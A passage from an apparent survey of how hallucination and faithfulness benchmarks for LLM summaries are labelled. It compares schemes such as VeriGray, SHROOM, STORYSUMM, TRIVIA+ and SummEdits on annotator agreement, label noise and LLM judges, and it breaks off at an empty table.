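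The definitions also assume that the source and the world never contradict each other. If they did, every sentence that the source left open would become Out-Dependent, because a contradiction entails everything. But real sources contain mistakes, and the difference between faithful and true matters most when they do.

A bigger problem is that VeriGray's Out-Dependent label covers two kinds of statement. Some need outside knowledge to connect them to the article, as when a reader has to know about green jackets to understand what it says about Nicklaus. Others add correct facts that the article never mentions, such as Nicklaus's birthplace supplied from a model's memory. "It is the largest in the district" would likewise be Out-Dependent if a web page confirmed it and Fabricated if none did. Someone checking whether a model sticks to a contract would want to fail the additions from memory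 but might accept statements that only need background knowledge to interpret the text, and VeriGray's labels can't separate the two.

### Do sharper definitions make annotators agree?

VeriGray doesn't show that they do, because Ding and colleagues report no agreement between annotators who worked independently. One of two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled each sentence, and the other reviewed the label. The annotation software blocked any label that conflicted with the annotator's answers along the decision tree. Five LLM judges then checked the sentences with clear labels, and the annotators rechecked any label a judge disagreed with. The checking method comes from Seo and colleagues, who also collected disputed examples from older benchmarks in GrayFacts.

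These steps should catch many slips, but they can't show whether two people using the same definitions would choose the same labels, which was the problem the definitions were meant to solve. A reader thanked in the paper's acknowledgements corrected dozens of annotation errors, so the labels weren't easy to get right even with these steps.

Ding and colleagues also list FaithBench labels that they consider mistaken. In one case, all the annotators had accepted a summary that mentions the 2014 Booker Prize, although the source only says that the prize was in its 46th year. The new label, Out-Dependent, is correct by the definitions.

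Another correction is less convincing. In the source, Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", but the summary says the warnings were to leave Syrian airspace. All the FaithBench annotators had labelled this unwanted. Ding and colleagues label it Ambiguous because of the word "its". In the passage they quote, "its" could refer to Turkey or conceivably to the jet, but hardly to Syria, so the original annotators seem to have been right.

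In the table, about 15% of all sentences are unfaithful if the disputed ones count as faithful, and about 25% if they count as unfaithful. For GPT-5, the share rises from 6% to 22% because 16% of its sentences are disputed, the highest rate of any model, tied with DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-8B has the highest share of unfaithful sentences (32%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest (3%).

The difference grows under the strict rule. Ding and colleagues found that one unfaithful sentence is a poor predictor of whether the next will be unfaithful, so treating sentences as independent is reasonable. On that assumption, a five-sentence summary, about the average length in VeriGray, would fail 27% of the time at GPT-5's lower rate and 71% of the time at its higher one. These documents come from a collection chosen to be difficult, so neither figure applies to GPT-5's ordinary summaries.

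### Testing detectors on disputed sentences

In their main test, Ding and colleagues leave out the disputed sentences and measure how well detectors separate faithful from unfaithful ones. They also propose a second measure, the ranking loss, which includes everything except the No-Fact sentences. It puts the labels in order from Contradicting, through Fabricated, Ambiguous, Out-Dependent and Implicitly-Supported, to Explicitly-Supported. It then takes every pair of sentences with different labels. A detector loses a full point if it puts the pair in the wrong order and half a point if it gives both the same verdict. The loss is the average over all pairs:

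*L* = (1/|*P*|) Σ ( 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) < *f*(*x*ⱼ)] + ½ · 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ⱼ)] )

Here *P* is the set of pairs in which *x*ᵢ has the more faithful label, *f* is the detector's verdict, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the table, Lynx and MiniCheck are models trained specifically to detect hallucinations, and the others are general models with VeriGray's definitions in the prompt.

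| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 33.4% |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 38.7% | 42.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 44.3% |

A ranking loss of 32% is not as bad as it sounds, because no detector in this test could have reached zero. Each verdict counts only as faithful or unfaithful, so many pairs with different labels have to tie. Based on the published shares, a detector that passed exactly the explicitly and implicitly supported sentences would have a loss of about 17%. One that passed only the explicitly supported sentences would have a lower loss, about 9%, even though it would reject valid inferences. With two-way verdicts, a detector can score better by being stricter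 than the definitions. The measure would suit detectors that give a score with many levels.

The general models were bad at recognizing disputed sentences. GPT-5 labelled most of the Out-Dependent sentences it missed as faithful, as a reader who already knew the outside facts would. With web pages, its Out-Dependent labels were more often correct, but it found no more of the cases. This was a favourable test, because the pages were the ones that the annotators had saved while labelling. GPT-5 had also been one of the five judges whose objections sent labels back for review, which may have moved some labels towards its own answers.

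A company could use the distinction between explicit and implicit support to decide which sentences people need to check. GPT-5 with retrieval could pass more than 60% of the sentences, with hallucinations making up under 4% of those passed, and people could check the rest.

### Ambiguity in meeting summaries

VeriGray found almost no ambiguous sentences, but *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* found many. Professional linguists looked at 770 summary sentences about meetings from TofuEval, and the final labels mark 131 of them, or 17%, as ambiguous. A sentence counts if it has several plausible interpretations, given the source, that lead to opposite verdicts on faithfulness. The taxonomy has 16 types of ambiguity, most of them in three groups:

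| Group | Share of ambiguous sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 29% | The parents rescued a boy from a pit; the summary says they "jumped in" |
| Meaning | 29% | The source has a "converted trawler", the summary a "fishing boat" |
| Context | 34% | The summary applies a remark about some illnesses to medical cannabis in general |

The remaining 7% didn't fit any group. Most of the gap between 17% and under 1% probably comes from the different definitions, though the texts also differ. Under this taxonomy, a sentence can be ambiguous because it relies on an inference or on common sense. Many of the same sentences would be Implicitly-Supported or Out-Dependent in VeriGray.

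Many of the types also apply only if the problem makes the sentence "noticeably harder" to assess. Under the guidelines, the example of streets closing for a festival meets this condition. The example of a school board that "decided to invest more in music education" after approving $500,000 for the music department does not, because the step is too obvious. Annotators can reasonably disagree about how obvious a step is, and therefore about whether to label a sentence as open to disagreement.

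The agreement figures suggest that they did. The paper gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.73 for whether a sentence is ambiguous, but this describes the final dataset, after two experts had read both annotators' answers and settled every case. Before that review, kappa was about 0.40. If each linguist marked 17% of the sentences as ambiguous, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that the other linguist also marked only about half of them. The 0.73 therefore reflects the effect of the review more than how clearly people can recognize ambiguity.

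After the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, several LLM-based detectors agreed better with the human labels on the rest. This could be because ambiguity causes disagreement, or because the experts had picked out difficult sentences, and removing those makes almost any test easier.

The study also tried to find ambiguous sentences automatically. One method asked Llama 3 for a verdict on each sentence 41 times and looked for divided answers. Its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that a model can give the same answer nearly every time even when two answers are defensible. Giving the model the taxonomy raised balanced accuracy to 59%. The best method, at 71%, had several copies of the model argue for opposite verdicts and then assessed whether both sides had a sound case.

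### Unsupported by the reference, or false?

Some disagreements come from the labeling criterion, even when the text is clear. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. In such benchmarks, the model answers from memory, without a source, and a program compares its answer with a short reference such as "Melbourne".

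The study writes two criteria as formulas. For an answer *a* and a reference *R*, each gives 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

*y*(faith) = 1 if *a* contains a claim *c* such that *R* ⊭ *c*

*y*(fact) = 1 if *a* contains a claim *c* such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is specific, checkable and false

Suppose the question is which city the River Yarra flows through:

| Answer | *y*(faith) | *y*(fact) |
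|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

The criteria differ only on the second answer, which adds something true. Two annotators who applied *y*(fact), and could look things up, independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.808. The study uses one annotator's labels as the standard for all 900 answers.

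Valjakka and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini a prompt for each criterion. It flagged 53% of the answers that the annotator had accepted when prompted to check faithfulness, and 11% when prompted to check factual correctness. Rewriting the prompts so that both were short or both detailed made much less difference, so the criterion caused most of the change.

They also tested the explanation directly. Another model trimmed 140 answers that both annotators had accepted, deleting everything except the core answer without changing the remaining words. After a human check, 138 remained. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the trimmed ones. This supports the idea that true additions cause many of the false alarms. It doesn't prove that they cause the whole drop, because the trimmed answers were about a third as long, and a judge that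 makes random mistakes would make fewer of them on shorter texts. Some of the deleted text also wasn't factual content, such as a model's remarks about being an AI.

These false alarms are errors only because the benchmark is supposed to measure correctness. "Melbourne" is a sample answer, and nobody expects it to contain everything true about the city. In summarization, the source is a whole document and the user has usually asked for what it says, so a benchmark should catch unsupported additions. Valjakka and colleagues make this point themselves. Their result does not justify relaxing the definition of faithfulness for summaries.

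The finding more relevant to summaries is that two strong judge models applied the same prompt very differently. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that contradicts the reference or isn't supported by it, and forbids outside knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the answers that the annotator had accepted, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the instruction literally, while Claude seems to have let harmless additions pass. With the factual correctness prompt, which explains how to treat information missing from the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 76 and Claude flagged 54. Human annotators may split in the same way when a guideline requires claims to be "supported" but doesn't explain how to label true claims that the document doesn't contain.

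### Publishing the votes

Another approach is to record how annotators voted instead of assuming one correct label. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition for hallucination detectors that takes this approach. Five paid annotators judged each of 4,000 short translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions, answering yes or no to whether it contained only information that the reference supported. The dataset gives both the majority label and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination.

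The organizers scored detectors on accuracy and Spearman correlation. Accuracy measures how often a detector matches the majority label. Spearman correlation compares the order of the detector's probabilities with the order of the annotators' vote shares. If all five annotators reject one text and three of five reject another, both texts have the same majority label, but a detector gets a better correlation if it is more confident in rejecting the first.

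Annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the texts. In one case, they had to decide whether "cigarette" covers anything that people smoke or only tobacco. Mickus and colleagues read the splits as tentative evidence that hallucination is a matter of degree, but warn that more votes might make the split cases clearer.

The warning matters because careless errors can produce the same split votes as real disputes. If every text had an obvious correct label and each annotator independently got 20% of them wrong, 26% of the texts would still end with a vote of three to two. To check for carelessness, the organizers read 200 judgements by ten annotators, including the five fastest, and found a sensible reason for every one. That makes an error rate of 20% unlikely, although people can often think of a reason for a wrong answer too.

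Five votes are also a small sample. If exactly half of all readers would reject a text, five randomly chosen readers will still agree completely or split four to one 37.5% of the time, making the text look fairly clear.

A detector that was right on every clear text and guessed on the split ones would be about 85% accurate. Mickus and colleagues say that the best entries did no better on the harder texts than guessing would predict. By accuracy alone, the best detectors differ mainly in how lucky they are on questions that people can't settle. The correlation partly avoids this problem, because a detector gets credit for being unsure.

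The next year's competition, Mu-SHROOM, instead used answers to questions in 14 languages and had annotators mark the hallucinated words. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that a span becomes a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators mark it and a "soft" one if at least one does. According to *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), the soft labels give each token's probability of being part of a hallucination. Detectors have to predict both. For hard labels, the score is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "20 beds" and the detector marks "with 20 beds", the score is 7/12, or 0.58.

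Neither competition tested faithfulness to a long document. The first competition's organizers left out summarization because they considered its annotations too unreliable for their purposes. It is therefore still unclear whether vote shares would work for summaries, where annotators seem to disagree most.

### A stricter rule, another label or a vote count

The methods give quite different records of the two disputed sentences about the clinic. The votes in the last row are invented.

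| Method | "It closed during the COVID-19 pandemic" | "The repairs added eight beds" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict guideline | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| FaithBench | Benign | Questionable |
| VeriGray | Out-Dependent | Ambiguous |
| Five votes | 2 of 5 reject it | 3 of 5 reject it |

A stricter guideline is the easiest option to adopt because it keeps two labels, so every existing detector and leaderboard can use it. It suits matters that the designers can decide for themselves, such as RAGTruth's rule about empty fields in restaurant data. But a strict rule marks sentences as unfaithful even when hardly any reader would object to them, such as one that adds President Biden's first name. Annotators may then stop following the rule without saying so, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done. A rule about outside knowledge also doesn't settle how to label a sentence with two meanings.

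An intermediate label lets users of the benchmark choose their own rule for disputed cases afterwards, as with FaithBench's three rankings. But it replaces one boundary with two, and it may not improve agreement unless annotators recognize disputed cases reliably. Suppose that with two labels, each annotator tosses a coin on a disputed sentence, so two annotators agree half the time. With a third label, suppose each annotator recognizes a disputed sentence with probability *q* and otherwise still tosses the coin. They then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)²/2, which is above one half only if *q* is more than two thirds. The linguists who labelled the meeting summaries probably fell below that threshold before the experts became involved.

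An intermediate label can also make detectors look better than they are. VeriGray's figure of 83.6% excludes the disputed sentences, but a company using the detector can't exclude them because nobody has marked them in advance.

With vote counts, nobody has to define a disputed case, and the counts can be turned into a majority label or a strict one later. They also suit rankings, since a sentence that two of five people reject can count as 0.4 of a hallucination. But they are expensive. SHROOM needed 20,000 judgements for 4,000 short texts, and having five people read a long document costs far more. A three-to-two vote also doesn't show whether the two knew less about golf, read "in 2007" differently or weren't paying attention. FaithBench's annotators explain most of their labels in written notes, which are more helpful for finding the reason.

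The best way to handle a disputed case probably depends on the kind of dispute. Whether to allow outside knowledge depends mostly on the benchmark's purpose. A test for models that read contracts can forbid it, and a test for news summaries can allow what most readers know, as long as the guideline gives examples. No guideline can remove one meaning from a sentence that has two incompatible ones, but if such sentences are as rare as in VeriGray, designers can drop them and lose little data. Extra votes are most useful for inferences, since people accept them to different degrees.

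Researchers could fairly easily test whether a stricter guideline or an intermediate label improves agreement. They could give the same summaries to three separate groups of annotators, one with two labels, one with the stricter guideline and one with the intermediate label, and compare agreement within each group before its members confer. FaithBench, VeriGray and the study of meeting summaries each used only one scheme, and each settled or revised its labels by discussion or review.

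## Collecting more reliable labels from people

Benchmark designers can train and test annotators, give them smaller units to judge, highlight likely evidence, collect extra votes or have annotators discuss their labels. Any of these may raise agreement, but annotators also agree when they all overlook the same error. In one study, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 but missed 25 of 60 unfaithful summaries. Checking annotators on items with known answers, such as summaries in which researchers planted errors, gives better evidence that a method reduces mistakes.

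### Training and qualification tests

Krishna and colleagues screened annotators for LongEval, their study of long summaries, by testing them on clauses from summaries of science fiction stories. The researchers knew the right answers because they had changed half of the clauses by swapping a name or adding a negation. Freelancers hired through Upwork who had writing experience were right 90% of the time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, were right 62% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. The MTurk workers already had Amazon's "Master's" qualification and an approval rate above 90%, so a good record on the site was not enough to identify accurate annotators.

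*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with 96 language-model summaries of short stories from Reddit. Four MTurk workers and four Upwork freelancers judged each summary, and a group's label was "faithful" if at least three of its four members accepted the summary. The MTurk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork freelancers 64%. Three of the researchers labelled the same summaries and, after discussion, passed 55%.

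Selecting people who agree with each other is less effective. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) put 200 MTurk workers through a qualification test and then a long task rating whether summaries included the most important information. They kept 12 workers, at a total cost of $514. In the rating task, the best pairs of workers agreed more closely than three researchers did (a kappa of up to 0.55, against 0.27). But on a later sample, the workers' answers matched experts' judgements less well than the team had hoped.

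There is less evidence about training. None of these studies tested it properly, either by measuring the same people's accuracy before and after training or by comparing trained annotators with untrained ones.

### Smaller units and highlighted evidence

LongEval found that annotators' scores varied less when they judged clauses instead of whole summaries, but the size of the improvement depended on the material. For summaries of stories, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 points to 6.8. For summaries of biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and only from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether annotators also made fewer errors.

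Judging only half of the clauses saves work but loses some of this consistency, raising the standard deviation by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, annotators who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more than those who rated the text as a whole. Sampling can also miss the only error in a summary. Krishna and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem in 2023, when models made many errors.

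Highlighting the sentences in the source that seem relevant to a clause might be expected to help annotators find errors. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 50 altered clauses and 50 unaltered ones:

| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss's kappa | Median seconds per clause | Seconds for each of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
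| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Highlights helped annotators start faster but didn't make them more accurate, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. However, the planted errors were fairly obvious, and at 93% accuracy there was little room for improvement. The annotators said the program's highlights were least useful for unsupported clauses. This makes sense, because these clauses have no evidence to highlight, so the annotator has to search the whole document to be sure.

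### Different protocols find different errors

The kappa of 0.85 comes from STORYSUMM's main labels. Three Upwork freelancers judged every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Subbiah and colleagues suspected that the freelancers had missed errors, so they labelled the summaries in two other ways. In one, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new freelancers considered the list before giving their own verdicts.

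The researchers then made a final list of unfaithful summaries. They accepted all those found with the first two methods, and personally checked those found with the third.

| Method | Summaries marked unfaithful | On the final list of 60 | Found by this method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 6 |

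The third method found the most errors but also raised 15 false alarms. It caught a summary in which a man rejects a woman's advances and calls her a Karen. In the story, the man does reject her, but his husband insults her. Only the sentence-by-sentence method caught a summary that switches between "he" and "her" for a male narrator.

The three researchers initially all agreed on only 46% of the summaries. After discussion they agreed on all of them, but they had still missed 17 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, including 11 that the freelancers had caught. Discussion can correct an error that at least one person has noticed, but it is unlikely to reveal one that everybody missed. It can also let a confident person talk others out of a correct label. FaithBench's annotators also agreed much more after discussing their first labels, so its labels may have the same problems.

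The final list is not a perfect answer key either. It includes every summary that the first two methods marked, so no mark by either method could count as a false alarm. Some of the errors are also disputable. In one story, a terrier believes that his name is Tomorrow, and the researchers rejected a summary that calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow" because readers can infer that this isn't his real name. Some readers would accept that summary, so the freelancers may have missed fewer real errors than the table suggests.

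Missed errors also affect how detectors compare with people. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 67% when measured against the freelancers' labels, and the researchers had 69%, so the detector looked almost as good as an expert. When both were measured against the final list, the detector scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The researchers' score is inflated because their own labels had gone into that list. But they had also lost points under the freelancers' labels for finding errors that the freelancers had missed.

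### Extra votes in TRIVIA+

The benchmark TRIVIA+ combines several of these methods. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected 3,224 answers that three models had written from supplied documents. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. To get more hallucinations, the researchers chose questions on which one of the models had given an answer with few words in common with the reference answer. Of the answers collected, 35% were labelled unfaithful.

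Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The supplementary label was only for text such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". The guidelines cover several kinds of disputed case. For example, annotators could look up general terms, but not facts about particular people, events or dates. So if the source mentions "Docter" and the answer calls him Pixar's chief creative officer, the label is "not mentioned".

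The annotators had two rounds of training, in which the researchers checked their work and explained systematic mistakes. Afterwards, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators made mistakes independently and had only two labels to choose from, pairs who agreed would be right 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). With four labels the figure should be higher, because two people who are both wrong may choose different labels. The actual 89% suggests that annotators tend to make mistakes on the same sentences.

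For about a third of the data, Chen and colleagues added votes only where annotators disagreed. Two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if no label then had three of the four votes, another two voted. This would take an average of 3.0 votes per sentence and give the right label 90% of the time, assuming two possible labels, independent mistakes and a coin toss to settle any remaining ties. Under the same assumptions, giving every sentence three votes would produce the right label only 87% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the disputed sentences are harder than average.

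Only sentences on which the first two annotators disagree get extra votes, so those votes can't correct a mistake that both annotators make. At 77% accuracy, two annotators would agree on about 65 of every 100 sentences. If they are wrong on 11% of those, about 7 wrong labels go uncorrected.

For the other two thirds of the data, the researchers removed several weak annotators and collected three votes on every item. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 on items with three independent votes. The paper reports the annotators' accuracy after training, but not the accuracy of the final labels.

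Each sentence got the label that most annotators chose, and the whole answer got the strictest of its sentences' labels. For example, one three-sentence answer describes the Battle of Gettysburg. The source supports the dates and the description of the battle as a turning point, but it doesn't give the figure of "over 50,000 casualties", so the whole answer is labelled unfaithful.

Document length may also affect the labels. Annotators marked 40% of answers as unfaithful when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters, but 28% when it had more than 5,000. The short and long documents come from different collections, which could explain the gap, or annotators may have missed more errors in the long ones.

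### The Dawid-Skene model

Chen and colleagues identified the weak annotators with the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates how reliable each annotator is without an answer key. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 for combining conflicting records of patients' answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has a fixed table of error rates. With two labels, the table shows how often the annotator flags unfaithful responses and how often they flag faithful ones.

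If we knew the true labels, we could count each annotator's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the most likely labels. The usual method starts with a guess and alternates between the two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have labelled 20 responses:

| Responses | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| 1 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
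| 3 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| 3 | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| 2 | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |

1. Take the majority labels as a first guess, which makes 7 responses unfaithful and 13 faithful.
2. Estimate the error rates from this guess. Ana flagged all 7 unfaithful responses and 2 of the 13 faithful ones. Ben and Cara each flagged 4 of the 7 and none of the 13.
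3. Use these rates to reconsider each response. For the two that only Ana flagged, the weight for "unfaithful" is 7/20 × 7/7 × 3/7 × 3/7, or 0.064. The weight for "faithful" is 13/20 × 2/13 × 1 × 1, or 0.10. The probability that each is unfaithful is therefore 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.10), or 39%.
4. Count each of the two as 39% unfaithful, estimate the error rates again and repeat.

The probability rises to 60% in the second round and 73% in the third, and eventually approaches 100%. The model overrules the majority on these two responses because Ben and Cara seem to miss many errors, while Ana seems to raise few false alarms. In general, the weight for a label *k* is

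π*ₖ* × θ₁*ₖ* × θ₂*ₖ* × …

where π*ₖ* is the estimated share of items whose true label is *k*, and each θ is the estimated chance that one annotator would give the vote they gave if *k* were true.

Dawid-Skene can work well in simulations, where the true labels are known. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), when annotators' error rates depended on the true label, Dawid-Skene gave the right label 88% of the time with three votes per item, compared with 79% for a majority vote. The gap was about 3 points when error rates didn't depend on the true label and no annotator was worse than chance.

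The model assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed, but real annotators' mistakes can be correlated. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time, and faithful and unfaithful responses are equally common. If two accept a response and one rejects it, the odds under the model are 4 to 1 that it is faithful. But if the two who accept it always give the same label, the second adds no information and the odds should be even.

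Faithfulness labels often break this assumption. Ben and Cara may both accept the sentence about the clinic's closure because they know that 2021 fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. If they often do this, the model may rate Ana, who follows the strict rule, as flagging too much. Removing "weak" annotators on that basis could remove the most careful one. TRIVIA+ measured annotators' accuracy during training but doesn't report whether the people it removed were also the least accurate.

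Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many judges vote, even if each is better than chance. In their example, nearly all the judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and the method treats this as overwhelming evidence. The proof covers specially chosen patterns of error, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Majority voting also fails when most people share a mistake, but *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) finds it less sensitive than Dawid-Skene to wrong assumptions about how annotators err.

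*JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method that allows for two explanations when judges agree: the current label is correct, or the judges share a bias. It estimates the probability of each and updates both estimates as new judgements arrive. Votes alone may still not show which explanation is correct. New annotators using a different protocol, as in STORYSUMM, or a set of planted errors would be better at distinguishing them.

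### What wrong labels do to detectors

Chen and colleagues also deliberately made four noisy sets of labels for TRIVIA+ to see how label errors would affect detectors' scores. An LLM judge produced one set, and in each of the other three, 15% of the labels were wrong. The first of those three used all the dissenting labels from randomly chosen annotators, as if those people had been badly trained. The second replaced randomly chosen final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed, and the third flipped labels at random. Chen and colleagues report 15% noise in all four sets, but they also report that the LLM's labels are 74.9% accurate, which means about 25% of them are wrong.

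The table gives each detector's accuracy, in percent, against each set. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers and checks whether they are consistent. The next three detectors are versions of one LLM judge, and the last is a small model trained on TRIVIA+'s original labels.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | LLM judge | Judge with three examples | Judge with an optimized prompt | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
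| Original | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| LLM judge's labels | 74.7 | – | 93.0 | 91.3 | 68.5 |
| Dissenting annotators | 71.0 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| Dissenting labels | 69.2 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Random flips | 57.8 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 60.5 |

Using the LLM's labels greatly inflated the scores of detectors that resemble the LLM. The judge with three examples rose from 74% to 93%, mostly because it made the same mistakes as the labels. The basic judge has no score in that row, presumably because it would be graded against itself. Chen and colleagues describe the bias as affecting LLM-based detectors in general, since SelfCheckGPT's F1 score also rose, but its accuracy fell slightly. The judge flags about a third more answers than the annotators did, and F1 tends to rise when more answers are labelled as hallucinations.

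If 15% of the labels are flipped at random, a detector with true accuracy *a* should have a measured accuracy of 0.85*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*), or 0.15 + 0.7*a*. A perfect detector would score 85%, and two detectors 10 points apart would seem only 7 points apart. The three versions of the judge scored within about a point of this prediction. SelfCheckGPT and the trained detector did much worse than predicted, perhaps because the researchers set these two detectors' cut-offs to get the best F1 score on the test labels.

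Mistakes by real annotators had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 1 to 6.5 points. Some of the same answers seem to be difficult for both detectors and people, so a detector's mistake sometimes matches a wrong label and is counted as correct. A benchmark with 15% human error may therefore give a fairly realistic score, but only because it counts some of the detector's mistakes as correct.

Noisy training labels did less damage. The trained detector's F1 score fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64 with each kind of noise. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with labels from the LLM or dissenting annotators, but didn't fall with random flips. These results are only weak evidence of harm, because the test set has 645 answers and each accuracy figure therefore has a margin of error of more than 3 points. The performance of the judges with examples or an optimized prompt hardly changed,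 since they used only a few labelled examples.

### Editing a verified summary

SummEdits makes the labelling task itself easier. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) start with a document and one summary of it. An annotator checks the summary against the document and discards it if it is unfaithful or badly written. GPT-3.5 Turbo then produces about 30 versions of the summary, each with a small edit. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the benchmark leaves out the borderline ones.

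In the clinic example, the verified summary might be "It opened in March 2019 with 12 beds". Changing "opened" to "started operating" keeps the summary consistent with the document, but changing 12 to 20 makes it inconsistent. An annotator who has already checked the original summary only has to consider what the edit changed. If an edit inserted "The repairs added eight beds", the annotator could label it borderline and drop it.

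The benchmark has 6,348 summaries in ten domains, including news, US bills, Shakespeare scenes and sales calls. Before starting, the two hired annotators practised on ten sets of edits that the researchers had already labelled, and discussed any differences. They kept discussing unusual cases during the project. At least a fifth of the summaries in each domain had more than one annotator, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.82. It rose to 0.92 after the researchers removed every summary that any annotator had called borderline, so part of the high agreement comes from leaving out hard cases.

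The method is also cheap. The whole benchmark cost about $3,000 and took about 150 hours, or less than a minute and a half per summary. Laban and colleagues estimate that labelling each new domain the way FRANK did would cost about 20 times as much.

However, if the annotator overlooks an error in the original summary, every harmless edit of that summary will get the wrong label. The second annotator may also miss the error, especially if they concentrate on the edits. High agreement on the edits is therefore weaker evidence that the original summaries are free of errors, and Laban and colleagues didn't plant errors in the original summaries to test the annotators.

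The comparison between models and people is also somewhat unfair. Annotators had an estimated balanced accuracy of 91%, against 82% for GPT-4, but they could see the original summary and GPT-4 couldn't. When it could see the original, GPT-4 scored 89%.

The errors in SummEdits are artificial, and one model made all the edits. Of the inconsistent summaries, 78% contain a changed name or phrase and 48% contain a word swapped for its opposite. These errors may not resemble the ones models make when they summarize, and results in the TRIVIA+ paper suggest that the difference can matter a great deal. The paper's trained detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written hallucinations on request, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the hallucinations occurred naturally. A high score on SummEdits is therefore limited evidence that a detector will catch natural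 errors. The benchmark also can't rank models by how faithfully they summarize, because its summaries are edited versions.

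## Language models as annotators

People take a long time to check text against a source. For *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients. An LLM judge can do this much faster. Comparisons with human labels suggest that a judge usually ranks systems roughly correctly but often disagrees with people about individual sentences. The hallucination rates it estimates can also be far too high or too low, though researchers can correct them using a sample of human labels.

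### The TREC support study

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year, sets tasks for search systems and provides trained assessors to mark the results. One 2024 task asked systems to answer questions from a large collection of web passages and cite passages for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' labels with GPT-4o's on 45 submissions and 36 topics. Both labelled whether the first passage cited for a sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

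The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. The kappas below are calculated from the published totals.

| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's verdict |
|---|---|---|
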